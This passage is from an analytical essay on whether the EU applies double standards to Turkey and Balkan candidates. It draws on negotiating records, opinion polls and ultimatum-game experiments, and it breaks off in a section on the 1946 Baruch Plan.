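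Croatia's border dispute with Slovenia also blocked chapters, but the two governments agreed to arbitration within about a year, whereas Cyprus's veto on Turkey's education chapter is now 20 years old. A country holding the EU presidency could still get a Turkish chapter opened if it pushed hard enough, as Sweden did in December 2009 with the environment chapter, which Cyprus had been about to veto.

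### Bulgaria and Romania at the same stage

Croatia is a useful comparison with Turkey because the EU negotiated with both under the same rules. Bulgaria is another because its political record when its talks began was fairly close to Turkey's at the same point.

Freedom House, an American organisation, rates political rights and civil liberties on a scale from 1 (freest) to 7 (least free). In 1999 it gave Bulgaria 2.5 and Turkey 4.5. That wide gap supports the 1997 decision to put Bulgaria ahead, as do the Commission's reports. In 1998 the Commission judged that Bulgaria fulfilled the political criteria, though improvements were still needed for minorities. In its 1999 report on Turkey, it found that torture was "still widespread" and that a council dominated by generals played a major role in politics.

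Turkey's rating had improved to 3.0 by the time its talks started in 2005, which put it just outside the "free" category. Bulgaria had started its talks half a point better, just inside that category. The Commission also recorded a difference in 2004, when it concluded that Turkey "sufficiently" fulfilled the criteria. According to Müftüler-Baç and Çiçek, no earlier candidate's verdict had included such a qualifier.

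Bulgaria's and Turkey's negotiations were much less alike. Bulgaria's talks opened in February 2000, within months of the Commission's recommendation, and 16 months later, in June 2001, it had opened 19 chapters and provisionally closed ten. Turkey's talks opened a year after the Commission's recommendation, and 16 months later it had opened one chapter. Romania began talks on the same day as Bulgaria, and both joined in January 2007, despite the weak courts that kept them under monitoring.

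Half a point on a freedom index cannot account for the difference between 19 chapters and one. Some of the difference comes from the opening benchmarks that the EU introduced for Turkey and Croatia but had not required of Bulgaria. Turkey also needed more work than Croatia in many fields. But opening benchmarks can't explain the chapters that stayed unopened after the Commission had recommended opening them.

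Müftüler-Baç and Çiçek also claim that Bulgaria faced no political precondition unrelated to EU law. They treat the timetable for closing reactors at Kozloduy as part of the acquis, but the EU had no binding rules on reactor safety until 2009. On this point, Bulgaria's case was closer to Turkey's than Müftüler-Baç and Çiçek suggest.

Bulgaria faced vetoes after it had joined the EU. In 2011 the Commission judged it ready to join the Schengen area, but Finland, Germany and the Netherlands opposed its entry because of crime and corruption. Bulgaria became a full participant only in January 2025. Member governments therefore overrule the Commission's technical judgments on countries other than Turkey, including some already in the EU.

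### Studies for and against

Saatçioğlu tried to measure whether the EU was treating Turkey consistently. She scored each statement about Turkey's membership in 28 EU documents from 2002 to 2009 on a scale of 0 to 4. Statements scored higher the more firmly they tied progress towards membership to democratic reform, and scored 0 if they mentioned Cyprus, border disputes or the EU's absorption capacity.

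In 2003, for example, the Commission's statement that talks would open if Turkey met the political criteria by December 2004 scored 3 points. Its mentions of Cyprus, border disputes and "other related issues" in the same paper each scored zero, so the paper averaged 0.75, compared with 1.08 for all the documents from that year. Scores for the EU's statements fell from 2002 to 2005, while a separate score for the reforms Turkey passed rose. After 2005 Turkish reforms slowed as well. Saatçioğlu concludes that the EU's promise to Turkey was not credible.

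Part of that conclusion follows from how she scored the conditions. She gives zero to Cyprus and border disputes because she considers them illegitimate conditions, although EU leaders had raised them at the summit that made Turkey a candidate. The result also depends on how the Commission laid out its text. If the three other issues had appeared as a single item, the 2003 paper would have scored 1.5 instead of 0.75, with no change in what Turkey had to do. When she counted only the statements about the political criteria, the score never fell below 2, so the EU kept asking for democratic reform.

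She studied only Turkey, as she acknowledges, so her figures cannot show that the EU treated other candidates better. Her measure of Turkey's compliance counts laws without measuring how the authorities applied them, so it overstates compliance for any government that passes laws faster than it changes its practices.

Frank Schimmelfennig's comparison of Turkey, Serbia and Croatia is the main study on the other side. He found that progress towards membership followed each country's democratic record, as measured by Freedom House, and that attempts to freeze enlargement or replace membership with something else had failed. Saatçioğlu fairly objects that Freedom House measures only two broad things, while the EU's political criteria cover far more. A bigger weakness is that Schimmelfennig's study dates from 2008, only three years into Turkey's talks. The members had frozen eight chapters by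 then, but most of Cyprus's own vetoes came a year later.

Müftüler-Baç and Çiçek tested both explanations and found support for each. In their view, Turkey became a candidate later than Bulgaria and started talks five years after it because Turkey's record was weaker, but the talks then went slowly because of members' vetoes. *Comparative Eu Negotiations Between Türkiye and Croatia* similarly finds that the criteria form a settled framework but that geopolitics and the EU's internal politics decide the outcome.

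Turkey's charge that it was held to a different standard is largely right for the years from 2005 to about 2013. Its late start in negotiations was fair, but France and Cyprus then stopped it from opening chapters for reasons that had little to do with its conduct. No other candidate at the time faced so many vetoes for so long. The Commission was fairly consistent, as its recommendations to open chapters show, but this did little to help Turkey against the vetoes.

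Members had reasonable grounds to worry about Turkey's size. It would have become one of the two largest members, with a matching weight in Council votes and a large claim on farm and regional funds. A defender of France could argue that this made Turkey a different case. But the EU had promised in the framework's opening sentence to base the talks on "Turkey's own merits", and a government that thought the country too big could have said so in 1999, when the decision on candidacy needed its consent.

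### A customs union without a vote

Turkey is the only candidate in a customs union with the EU. Under the agreement, which took effect at the end of 1995, industrial goods cross the border without tariffs. In return, Turkey applies the EU's tariffs to goods from elsewhere and has to follow EU trade policy, including the EU's agreements with other countries, although it has no seat in the Council that decides on them.

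Suppose the EU signs a trade agreement with a distant country and drops its 10% tariff on that country's cars. The cars can land in Hamburg and travel on to Turkey duty-free, because goods cleared in the EU can circulate throughout the customs union. Turkish carmakers still pay the distant country's tariff until Turkey negotiates its own agreement. The distant country's government has little reason to hurry, because its exporters already have duty-free access to the Turkish market.

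The other candidates have free trade agreements with the EU, which let them set their own tariffs on imports from the rest of the world. Norway, which has no vote in the EU, adopts much more EU law than Turkey does but keeps its own trade policy.

Turkey accepted these terms freely, and they were easier to accept as a temporary arrangement. Many Turks believed in 1995 that membership was close, according to Müftüler-Baç and Çiçek, and as a member Turkey would have had a vote on trade policy. More than 30 years later, it still follows rules made by others. Turkish industry gained a great deal from free access to the EU market, so the customs union has not been a bad bargain overall, but it is unfair that the temporary part has lasted so long.

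Both sides want to revise the customs union agreement. But when the Council recorded in 2018 that accession talks were at a standstill, it also ruled out further work on modernising the customs union. This penalised Turkey for its political conduct in the area where its complaint is strongest. In May 2026 the Brussels think tank CEPS proposed updating the customs union according to "the principle of fairness", as one of several ways to prepare for a later return to democracy in Turkey.

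### Minority rights: what candidates must do and members need not

Candidates also say that the EU asks more of them than of its own members. Minority rights are the clearest test of this charge, because the EU set that requirement for candidates before it set one for members.

The 1993 criteria required candidates to protect minorities at a time when the EU's treaties contained no such requirement for members. Turkey's framework reflects this by describing the 1993 political criteria as "for the most part" included in the treaty later, since minority protection was left out. The Lisbon Treaty added the rights of people belonging to minorities to the EU's list of values in 2009, after Bulgaria, Romania and the ten entrants of 2004 had joined.

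EU members' practice on minority rights varies widely. France recognises no minorities on its territory and, like Turkey, has never signed the main European treaty on national minorities, a Council of Europe convention. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and both countries belong to it. Belgium, Greece and Luxembourg signed the convention but did not ratify it. In June 1999, six months before Turkey became a candidate, France's Constitutional Council ruled that a European charter on minority languages conflicted with the French constitution.

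Greece is the most awkward case for the EU, since it can veto Turkey's accession. It recognises a Muslim minority in its north-eastern region of Thrace, but not a Turkish one, and its courts dissolved an association there that had "Turkish" in its name. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that this violated freedom of association. Turkey's official position is similar, since both countries rely on a 1923 treaty that defines minorities by religion. Turkey recognises non-Muslims as minorities, but not Kurds.

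A French official could fairly reply that practice matters as well as law. Breton speakers could run schools and radio stations in 1999, while Turkey did not lift its ban on Kurdish broadcasting until 2002. The Commission was assessing a country where torture was common and the security forces had fought a long war in the Kurdish south-east, and no member had a comparable record.

The EU therefore had good reason to press Turkey on its treatment of Kurds, but a weak basis for presenting the demand as a standard that members already met. In the 1990s, the Commission also told Estonia and Latvia that their entry depended on respect for minorities, which there meant mostly Russian speakers. So the EU held applicants in general, not just Turkey, to a stricter standard than members. It could remove this double standard more easily than any other by checking its members against the same list.

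### After the democratic decline

Turkey's politics changed sharply in the 2010s. In June 2013 police put down large protests in Istanbul, and Germany insisted that a negotiating chapter due to open that month wait until the Commission had published its next report. The chapter opened in November. After a failed coup in July 2016, the government ruled by emergency decree for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. Turkey's score had the largest one-year fall of any country in Freedom House's 2017 report, and a year later Freedom House rated it "not free".

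In these years the EU reacted more slowly and less severely to Turkey than it did elsewhere, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if it had held Turkey to a harsher standard. In late 2015 it needed Turkey's help to reduce the number of refugees crossing to Greece. Two chapters opened, on economic and monetary policy in December 2015 and on the budget in June 2016. France had blocked both for years, and it let them through while conditions in Turkey were deteriorating.

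Saatcioglu, who had earlier found the EU's promise not credible, concludes in *Rising Illiberalism in the European Periphery* that European strategic interests overrode consistency towards Turkey in the refugee crisis. A paper described by the exile news site Turkish Minute similarly argues that Brussels softened its criticism of Turkey's democratic decline to secure the 2016 migration agreement.

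The members also never used the suspension clause, although it needed only a qualified majority. They took almost two years after the coup attempt to record that the talks were at a standstill. EU leaders moved faster with Georgia, declaring in June 2024 that its accession process had in effect halted, weeks after its parliament passed a law against foreign-funded organisations. Turkey had done far worse by 2018, but it was also much more important to the EU, as a NATO member and host to more than three million Syrian refugees.

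The broadest evidence on how the EU judged Turkey from 2014 to 2024 comes from *Framing conditionality in times of crisis* (Gürkan, Atikcan and Christou, 2026), which coded about 7,000 statements in official EU documents from those years by how they presented the conditions for Turkey. The European Parliament and the Commission put most weight on democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The European Council, made up of the members' leaders, more often prioritized security, migration and geopolitics. All three agreed on combining penalties with continued cooperation.

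The three institutions assess Turkey differently, and a Turkish official could cite this as proof that the EU has no single standard for it. But they differ more over Turkey's importance than over what it has done. The study also covers no other candidate, so it can't show whether the European Council speaks of Serbia or Ukraine in the same way. The institution with the most power over enlargement also focused least on Turkey's faults.

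Demir Murat Seyrek of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, instead groups the Commission with the member governments as "much more pragmatic" than the Parliament, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Brussels can't ignore Turkey. But can't embrace it either*. His view is an impression, while the study rests on thousands of statements, but officials may well be more pragmatic in meetings than in documents.

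Statements by individual leaders support Ankara's complaint better. In 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU had to complete the continent so that it did not fall under "Russian, Turkish or Chinese influence", according to *Turkophobia of Europe* (2026), a column in the pro-government Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, accused her of "applying double standards", according to bne IntelliNews' *Inconsistent messaging on Turkey shows EU cannot pretend to be geopolitical power*, and a Commission spokesperson quickly softened her remark. It is hard to imagine her saying the same of Serbia, which has closer ties to Moscow.

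The Commission's report of 4 November 2026 again found signs of backsliding in Turkey, according to Euronews. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied the same day with *Regarding the European Commission's 2026 Report on Türkiye* (2026), which called the EU's approach "prejudiced and unfair". It rejected the findings on the courts and fundamental rights as "unfounded allegations" that reflected the double standards of certain EU officials.

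The charge of a double standard fails when applied to Turkey's political conduct since 2016. The reply gives no example of another candidate that jailed its opponents and received a milder verdict. Much of the evidence on the courts also comes from outside the EU. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had failed to carry out an earlier judgment calling for the release of the businessman Osman Kavala, only the second time it had made such a finding against a state. Turkey, one of the Council of Europe's earliest members, helped write the rules of that system. More recently the authorities have jailed Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, and suspended the leader of the main opposition party, according to the Centre for European Reform's *The EU and Türkiye* (2026).

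The ministry also welcomed the Commission's findings on Turkey's market economy and used its trade data to argue for a new customs union. It needs to explain why it considers the Commission's staff reliable on competition but prejudiced on the courts.

The ministry's complaint about Cyprus is sounder. It says the EU adopts the Greek Cypriot position unconditionally and so cannot help settle the dispute. The EU could hardly take any other position, since it decides by unanimity and Cyprus is a member. In the same statement, the ministry asked both sides to honour the agreements they have signed. Turkey still does not apply the 2005 protocol to Cyprus, and Turkish Cypriots are still waiting for the direct trade that the Commission proposed in 2004.

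## Do the charges reflect belief or tactics? Speeches, polls and experiments

Turkey's government still accuses the EU of double standards, and the record supports the charge for some years but not for others. We can't infer from this whether Turkish leaders believe it. A government that complains as a bargaining tactic will usually settle if the EU offers it something, whereas one that feels wronged might refuse terms that would leave it better off.

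### Balkan leaders who set their own conditions

Some Balkan leaders have answered the EU's conditions with conditions of their own. Tzifakis and Vasdoka call this "reversed conditionality" in their 2025 study, *A Strategic–Relational Approach to European Union Enlargement*. A leader links cooperation on an EU concern, usually regional security, to concessions on the country's path to membership. The leader wants the EU to overlook slow reforms or speed up the process, and does not propose a different rule.

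Aleksandar Vučić, whose party has governed Serbia since 2012, does this subtly. He has never openly threatened to give up on the EU and side with Russia, but he makes sure Brussels sees that he could. Serbian troops joined yearly exercises with Russia and Belarus from 2015 to 2019 and again in 2021. In 2019, despite EU warnings, Serbia signed a free trade agreement with the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc that Russia leads. Vučić said such agreements would lose their meaning once Serbia joined the EU, "if we join at all". He also often accuses the EU of double standards over Kosovo and Ukraine.

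His conduct has been more cautious than his words. Serbia's army has trained more with NATO forces than with Russia's, and Serbia backed five of the six resolutions on the war in Ukraine that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2022 and 2023. Serbia has also reportedly sold large amounts of ammunition that reached Ukraine through other countries.

In April 2015 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, was much blunter, saying that Albania and Kosovo would unite either inside the EU or as a reaction to its "blindness or laziness". The Commission called this an unacceptable provocation. In 2017 Hashim Thaçi, then Kosovo's president, said that all Albanians in the region would form one country if the EU's doors stayed closed. In November 2018 Rama proposed a plan for unification by 2025, the year the Commission had said the first Balkan countries might join. When Thaçi tied the threat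 to visa-free travel in March 2019, the EU institutions did not react publicly.

The EU took Serbia's vague threat to move closer to Moscow more seriously than the explicit threat of Albanian unification. Tzifakis and Vasdoka attribute this largely to the outside support each leader had. Moscow welcomed Serbia's approaches. In a poll from May to July 2025, only 39% of Serbs said they would vote to join the EU, while 79% viewed Vladimir Putin favourably. No outside power supported Albanian unification. In 2018, 75% of Albanians and 64% of people in Kosovo liked the idea, but 85% and 66% preferred joining the EU.

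Neither leader got the EU to lower its conditions, but the EU tolerated Vučić's slow progress in meeting them. In 2021 the Commission's annual report found "limited progress" on the rule of law in Serbia, while Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told him in public that his reforms were "amazing to see".

Tzifakis and Vasdoka chose two cases in which leaders were clearly bargaining, so their study can't show how common the tactic is. They also had no private records and inferred the leaders' aims from public words and actions. Still, they note that these leaders did not appeal to shared norms when they bargained. Vučić used the fear of Russia as leverage, and his complaints about double standards seem to have been mainly background.

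Politicians used this tactic before the term existed. When the EU and Turkey were negotiating the customs union, Turkish prime minister Tansu Çiller warned that rejecting it could strengthen Islamic, anti-western forces (Soler i Lecha, 2023, *Hope and Despair*).

### How Turkish parties turned against accession

The best evidence on Turkish politicians comes from Gulmez's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Euroscepticism in Turkish Politics* (2013), which draws on interviews with members of parliament. It compares three parties: Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's AKP, which has governed since 2002; the secular CHP, which Atatürk founded; and the nationalist MHP.

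Gulmez separated EU demands that apply to every candidate from those that apply to one country. For the first type, he studied rules on minority rights and on land purchases by foreigners. For the second, he studied the demands on Turkey over Cyprus. He also examined the growing suspicion that the EU would never admit Turkey whatever it did.

Until 2006 the AKP government's position on EU membership reflected its strategy, while the opposition parties' positions reflected their ideology. The AKP had grown out of an Islamist movement whose last party the state had closed down, and it gained from being seen at home and abroad as pro-European. It passed many reforms, and Erdoğan played in an amateur football match with European politicians to win over sceptics such as the Austrian chancellor. The CHP called membership a "national cause" but opposed many of the reforms, especially those on the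 rights of minorities and foreigners, because it feared for the unity of the republic.

After the EU froze eight chapters in December 2006, all three parties became sceptical in much the same way. Gulmez attributes this to the EU's own conduct, above all the uncertainty about whether Turkey would ever get in.

An Islamic-rooted government and its secular rival adopted the complaint at about the same time, which would be unlikely if it were only ideology or party competition. The timing suggests that the grievance was at least partly sincere. But politicians who had always disliked the EU's conditions may also have felt free to say so once membership looked unlikely, because they no longer risked anything by criticising the EU. Both explanations predict the same timing, and interviews can't easily separate them, because a politician has good reason to give an interviewer the more honourable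 one.

### How to tell a grievance from a pretext

A sincere complaint about accession should follow something the EU has done to the candidate's bid. The EU became more critical of Serbia's government after observers found irregularities in the December 2023 elections, and Vučić told the Russian ambassador that he had "irrefutable evidence" of western support for protesters. The EU had not changed its terms for Serbia, so this looks like a convenient grievance. Turkey's complaints, by contrast, came after vetoes that did stop its progress towards membership.

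Someone with a sincere grievance should also be willing to give something up for it. According to Soler i Lecha, Turkish governments since the 1960s have systematically refused offers that might mean giving up on full membership. These refusals fit a country that cares about equal status, but they could also fit leaders who wanted to keep a popular goal alive without making the reforms it required.

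Vučić and Rama did nearly the opposite. On 28 February 2026 they published a joint article in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, proposing that their countries enter the single market and the Schengen area first, without a veto, a European commissioner or members of the European Parliament, as Euronews (2026) reported. In return for access, they offered to follow rules they would have no say in.

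In a commentary for the Tirana Times, Pollo (2026) thinks the two men wanted to avoid reforms, starting with the rule of law. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, rejected the proposal and questioned whether they knew how much they still had to achieve. Serbia's ambassador to the EU called her position unfair, according to Tanjug's *Apostolovic* (2026).

A more charitable interpretation is that candidates who think they will never get full membership may sensibly ask for part of it now. Serbia's foreign minister, Marko Đurić, said that he wants his country to have a vote but doesn't want to wait another ten or fifteen years while others set the pace, according to the Serbian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Đurić*. Pollo's explanation seems more likely for Serbia, where democracy has declined sharply under Vučić, but the offer alone can't prove it.

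How a leader responds to a proposed remedy can also help show whether he believes the charge. Mickoski's offer to amend North Macedonia's constitution with effect from the day it joins the EU is what we would expect from someone who mistrusts the EU but would otherwise accept the condition. It is also an easy offer for a politician who wants to look reasonable without passing anything that takes effect in his own term.

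### What people in candidate countries think

Opinion polls can show whether voters share the view their leaders express, although leaders and the media help to shape what voters think. The European Commission published the newest figures in June 2026, from face-to-face interviews with about 1,000 people in each country and more in Turkey.

WeBalkans' *Annual Survey 2026* (2026) covered 2,475 people aged 15 and over in Turkey in March and April. When asked "Overall, do you personally support or oppose Türkiye's accession to the EU?", 46% said they supported it. Interviewers also asked what was currently preventing membership, and the table shows the two most common answers in each country.

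| Country | Support accession | Main obstacles that people named |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 92% | Corruption (63%), organised crime (40%) |
| North Macedonia | 67% | Disputes with individual members (38%), corruption (37%) |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 64% | No political will at home (54%), corruption (54%) |
| Turkey | 46% | Country's economy (38%), EU's lack of interest (33%) |
| Serbia | 31% | Territorial disputes (26%), EU's lack of interest (26%) |

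Albanians and Bosnians mostly blame conditions at home. Macedonians and Turks are more likely to blame the EU or its members, and in Turkey 29% named disagreements with individual members. Members have blocked North Macedonia and Turkey most often, so people seem to be responding to how the EU treats their own country rather than repeating a general complaint about Brussels.

Serbia fits this pattern less well. Member states have not blocked it as much as they have Turkey or North Macedonia, and its government has refused to join the sanctions on Russia. Yet as many people named the EU's lack of interest as named territorial disputes. In the same WeBalkans (2026) survey, 58% of Serbs trusted Russia and 56% trusted China, but only 40% trusted the EU. Tzifakis and Vasdoka point out that pro-government media consistently portray Russia favourably and the EU unfavourably, so the government may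 have helped create some of the grievance it uses.

People can also feel that the process is unfair without knowing its details. In an older Turkish survey by the think tank TESEV, 22% named xenophobia or Islamophobia as the biggest obstacle to membership and only 3% named Cyprus, according to commonspace.eu's *69% of Turks favour EU membership and 50% want rapproachment with Armenia*. Yet the Cyprus dispute has blocked more of Turkey's negotiating chapters than any other issue. Many Turks probably saw it as an excuse, and some statements by European leaders gave them reason to.

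#### Support depends on the question

Turkish support for EU accession may have fallen by only about four points between 2025 and 2026, from 49.9% in a survey reported in Politis' *Survey shows strong youth backing for EU enlargement* to 46% in Şen's information note for the Turkish research foundation İKV. The note, *Türkiye, Batı Balkanlar ve Doğu Komşuluk Ülkelerinde AB'ye Yönelik Kamuoyu Algısı*, reports a larger fall, from 58% in 2025. But that 58% is the share who would vote yes in a referendum, which may include people without much enthusiasm for joining. İKV's own survey found 66% support in 2023.

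Serbian figures vary for the same reason. In May and June 2025, 42% of Serbs told the Balkan Barometer, a regional survey, that membership would be a good thing, according to European Western Balkans (2025). Respondents can also answer "neither good nor bad", as Marinoni notes. At about the same time, 39% said they would vote to join. The gap between those figures and the 31% recorded in 2026 is not reliable evidence of a trend.

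Comparing two answers from the same survey is safer. In Turkey, 60% said membership would bring more advantages than disadvantages, but only 46% supported it. So at least 14% of respondents saw a net advantage and still did not support accession. In Şen's figures, the gap is 12 points in Ukraine, 8 in North Macedonia and 2 in Albania. Some of these people are probably undecided or think the EU would never agree, but some may be refusing a deal they consider good, which is the behaviour that matters most here.

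#### Belief that membership will ever come

In the German Marshall Fund's undated survey *Avrupa Birliği Algısı Araştırması*, 39.7% of respondents said Turkey would never become a full member, the most common answer, and 12.9% said it would within five years. In 2026, 40% of respondents in Serbia also said their country would never join. In Montenegro, 62% expected to join within five years, up from 39% in 2025, according to the Commission's statement in EU Reporter's *Support for EU accession remains high across enlargement partners, latest surveys show*.

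These beliefs mostly match how far each country's talks have got.

#### North Macedonia

Pollsters have asked about the fairness of EU conditions most directly in North Macedonia. In October 2025 the Metamorphosis Foundation, a local organisation, surveyed 1,100 people by telephone. According to Truthmeter.mk's *EU membership but no concessions*, 69% agreed that the EU imposes unfair conditions on the country, and 68% agreed that it applies double standards. Asked whether the country should change its constitution to join as soon as possible, 51% were against and 28% in favour.

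Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, so these shares may be too high. But in another survey, run in 2026 by the Skopje research centre Eurothink, six in ten respondents found the EU's approach unfair, condescending or overly conditional, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. In the same survey, 58% considered accession beneficial and 66% called the EU the country's best long-term option.

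So most Macedonians think that the EU treats them unfairly, and most still want to join. BTA's *Support for EU Integration in North Macedonia on the Rise, Survey Shows* reports on a third survey, from late 2025, which found that support had risen to 71%, nearly ten points more than a year earlier. Resentment has not turned them against membership, but it has probably made them more opposed to one specific condition.

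### Experiments on unfair offers

People lose nothing by telling a pollster they would refuse a deal. Economists have studied whether people still refuse when it costs them money, mostly with the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player receives a sum, say €10, and proposes how to split it with a second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

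A responder who cared only about money would accept €1, but in practice responders reject offers below about a fifth of the total roughly half the time. Most proposers seem to expect this and offer 40 to 50%.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders react to the split itself or to the intention behind it. The proposer could offer 2 points out of 10 or, in some versions, choose one alternative that the responder could see. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the 2 points. The rejection rate was 18% when the proposer had no alternative and 9% when the only alternative was to offer nothing.

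The EU tells every candidate that it must accept the same acquis, so it appears to have no other offer to make. A country that sees its neighbour get easier treatment knows that the EU could have offered something else. If accession works at all like the game, double standards should cause more refusals than non-negotiable rules, even if both leave the country with the same terms.

The ultimatum game differs from accession because a responder who refuses also punishes the proposer, whereas the EU loses very little when North Macedonia refuses. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment*, changed the rules so that only the responder lost money by refusing. Rejections of unfair offers fell from 60–70% to 30–40%. Many people will evidently give up money to reject an unfair offer even when this punishes nobody else.

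People seem more willing to accept an unfair offer when more money is at stake. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in poor villages in India and found that rejections almost disappeared when the sum was worth many months' pay. EU membership is a very large prize, which may be why candidates complain for decades without withdrawing.

#### From individuals to governments

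Most players in these games are students who answer only for themselves. For *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 senior people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience. These players rejected low offers more often than students and the general public did, which undermines the idea that professionals accept any offer that leaves them better off. But the experiment involved modest sums and no voters, ministries or allies.

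Kertzer and Rathbun (2015), in *Fair is Fair*, combined a laboratory bargaining experiment with diplomatic archives from the 1920s and 1930s on Britain, France and Germany. They distinguished "prosocial" people, who care about the other side's outcome, from "proself" people, who care mainly about their own. Prosocial bargainers did not exploit a strong position as fully as proself ones. But when the other side kept acting selfishly, they responded by behaving much like proself bargainers.

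The archives make it more plausible that the laboratory result also holds for real negotiators, but they can't prove it. Diplomats' papers record the reasons diplomats wanted on file, and a few negotiators from one period are a small sample. For enlargement, the finding suggests that repeated hard bargaining can alienate even leaders who started out friendly to the EU. Turkey's government after 2006 might be an example, though Erdoğan's early friendliness may have been strategic.

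Brutger and Rathbun (2021), in *Fair Share?*, ran survey experiments in which Americans judged trade deals that differed in how much each country gained. Respondents cared about how the gains were divided as well as about their own country's gain. But they objected much more when the other country gained more than when the United States did.

If people elsewhere judge fairness in this way, a complaint can be both sincere and convenient. Citizens of a candidate country notice an unfair condition at once, while citizens of a member state may honestly see nothing wrong with it. The Turkish foreign ministry trusts the Commission's staff on the economy but not on the courts, which could be an honest bias of this type. Whether leaders believe their complaints may then matter less than whether they would drop them for a better offer.

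None of these experiments involved conditions that one government sets for another. The closest work, *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones 2019), used survey experiments in China to study criticism from abroad. It found that pressure over human rights could make people more satisfied with their government's record when the pressure came from a geopolitical opponent such as the United States. It also found that state media often report such criticism even though they could suppress it. A government can therefore gain at home by publicising foreign pressure.

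That result may not carry over to Skopje or Tirana, where most people regard the EU as a partner. It is more relevant to Serbia, where people trust Russia more than the EU. Survey experiments also measure opinions minutes after people read a short text, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes what a government does.

### Two routes from resentment to refusal

The experiments suggest that people often refuse unfair offers, but candidates rarely withdraw from accession. Part of the explanation is how much they stand to gain from membership. The rest may be that a government does not reject terms out of anger, as a person might. Its citizens' sense of unfairness affects its decision only by changing its calculations.

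Unfair treatment can make a candidate trust the EU's promise of membership less. If the EU broke its word to a neighbour, the candidate may expect the same. Unfair treatment can also lead voters or members of parliament to punish leaders who accept the conditions.

Suppose membership is worth *B* to a government, the burden of the reforms is *C*, and the domestic loss from accepting is *D*, all in the same units. Let *p* be the probability the government assigns to the EU delivering. The government accepts if *p* × *B* is greater than *C* + *D*.

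Suppose *B* is 10, *C* is 3, *D* is 1 and *p* is 0.8. The government accepts because its expected benefit, *pB*, is 8 and its total burden, *C* + *D*, is 4. If enough broken promises lower *p* to 0.3, the expected benefit falls to 3 and the government refuses. If *p* stays at 0.8 but public anger raises *D* to 8, the burden rises to 11 and the government also refuses. The two refusals look identical from outside, but a firmer guarantee could reverse only the first. In the second case, the government would refuse even if it were certain of membership, because the benefit of 10 would still be less than the burden of 11.

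Turkey mostly followed the first route. In Gulmez's account, uncertainty about membership turned parties that disagreed on nearly everything else into sceptics, and the reforms slowed. Pollo says much the same of the Balkans, where he thinks few people still expect full membership in the foreseeable future.

Perceived unfairness does not always lower that trust. In Eurothink's surveys, the share of Macedonians who expected their country to join within five years rose from 10.2% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2026, according to ALDA's *#Media4EU* (2026). Over the same period, more people saw the EU's attitude as unfair, arrogant and coercive. Some Macedonians seem to think the EU will probably let them in but treat them badly on the way.

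North Macedonia is therefore the clearest case of the second route. The majority against the constitutional change has barely changed since 2022, when 53% opposed further compromises with neighbours. Mickoski's party came to power after opposing the change, and any prime minister would need a two-thirds majority in parliament to pass something that about half the voters reject. In Albania, where 92% support accession and most people blame their own politicians for delays, a leader who accepted the EU's terms would take a much smaller political risk.

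A prime minister who tells voters for years that a condition is humiliating also makes it harder for any government to accept, including his own. This can help him in a negotiation, because he can truthfully say that parliament won't pass the change. Tzifakis and Vasdoka's comparison is consistent with this, since the EU took Vučić's threats seriously partly because Serbian voters agreed with him. But a charge that starts as a tactic can still constrain a leader who later wants to drop it.

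So far the EU has not yielded to this pressure over the Macedonian constitution. Mickoski's proposal would deal with both routes, since the amendment would take effect only when his country joined the EU. But Bulgaria would then have to trust that no later parliament in Skopje would repeal the amendment before accession, and it trusts such promises no more than Mickoski trusts the EU's.

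## How large powers responded to entry terms written by others: four cases

North Macedonia cannot build a European Union of its own, so its government can only hold out or accept the terms. Gruber's argument applies less to a large power, which can often build its own version or carry on without one. A complaint about unfair terms might be enough to keep such a power out.

Four cases since 1946 give rough evidence of how large powers respond to such terms. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and later stayed out of the US-led satellite organisation Intelsat. Russia declined a place in the EU's neighbourhood policy. China accepted strict terms to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO), then disputed how other members applied them. All three governments complained of unequal treatment, much as EU candidates do, but they also had other reasons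 for their decisions.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On June 14, 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the 12-country United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that the United States was offering to give up its atomic bombs, then the only ones in the world. Under his plan, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work in the world, starting with the raw materials. The Authority would license and inspect all other atomic work, and only it could do research on atomic explosives.

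The plan would take effect in stages. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to locate the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was in "effective operation" and countries had agreed on punishments for violations. Baruch gave no date for this, and a future charter would set the steps from one stage to the next.

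Baruch also said that no veto should protect a country that broke the agreement. The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block penalties, including penalties against itself. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for long debates.

American officials wrote the plan, though the Soviet Union had helped set up the talks. In December 1945 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joined his American and British counterparts in proposing the commission, and the resolution that created it already called for work in separate stages. An earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The plan's tougher enforcement was a late change.

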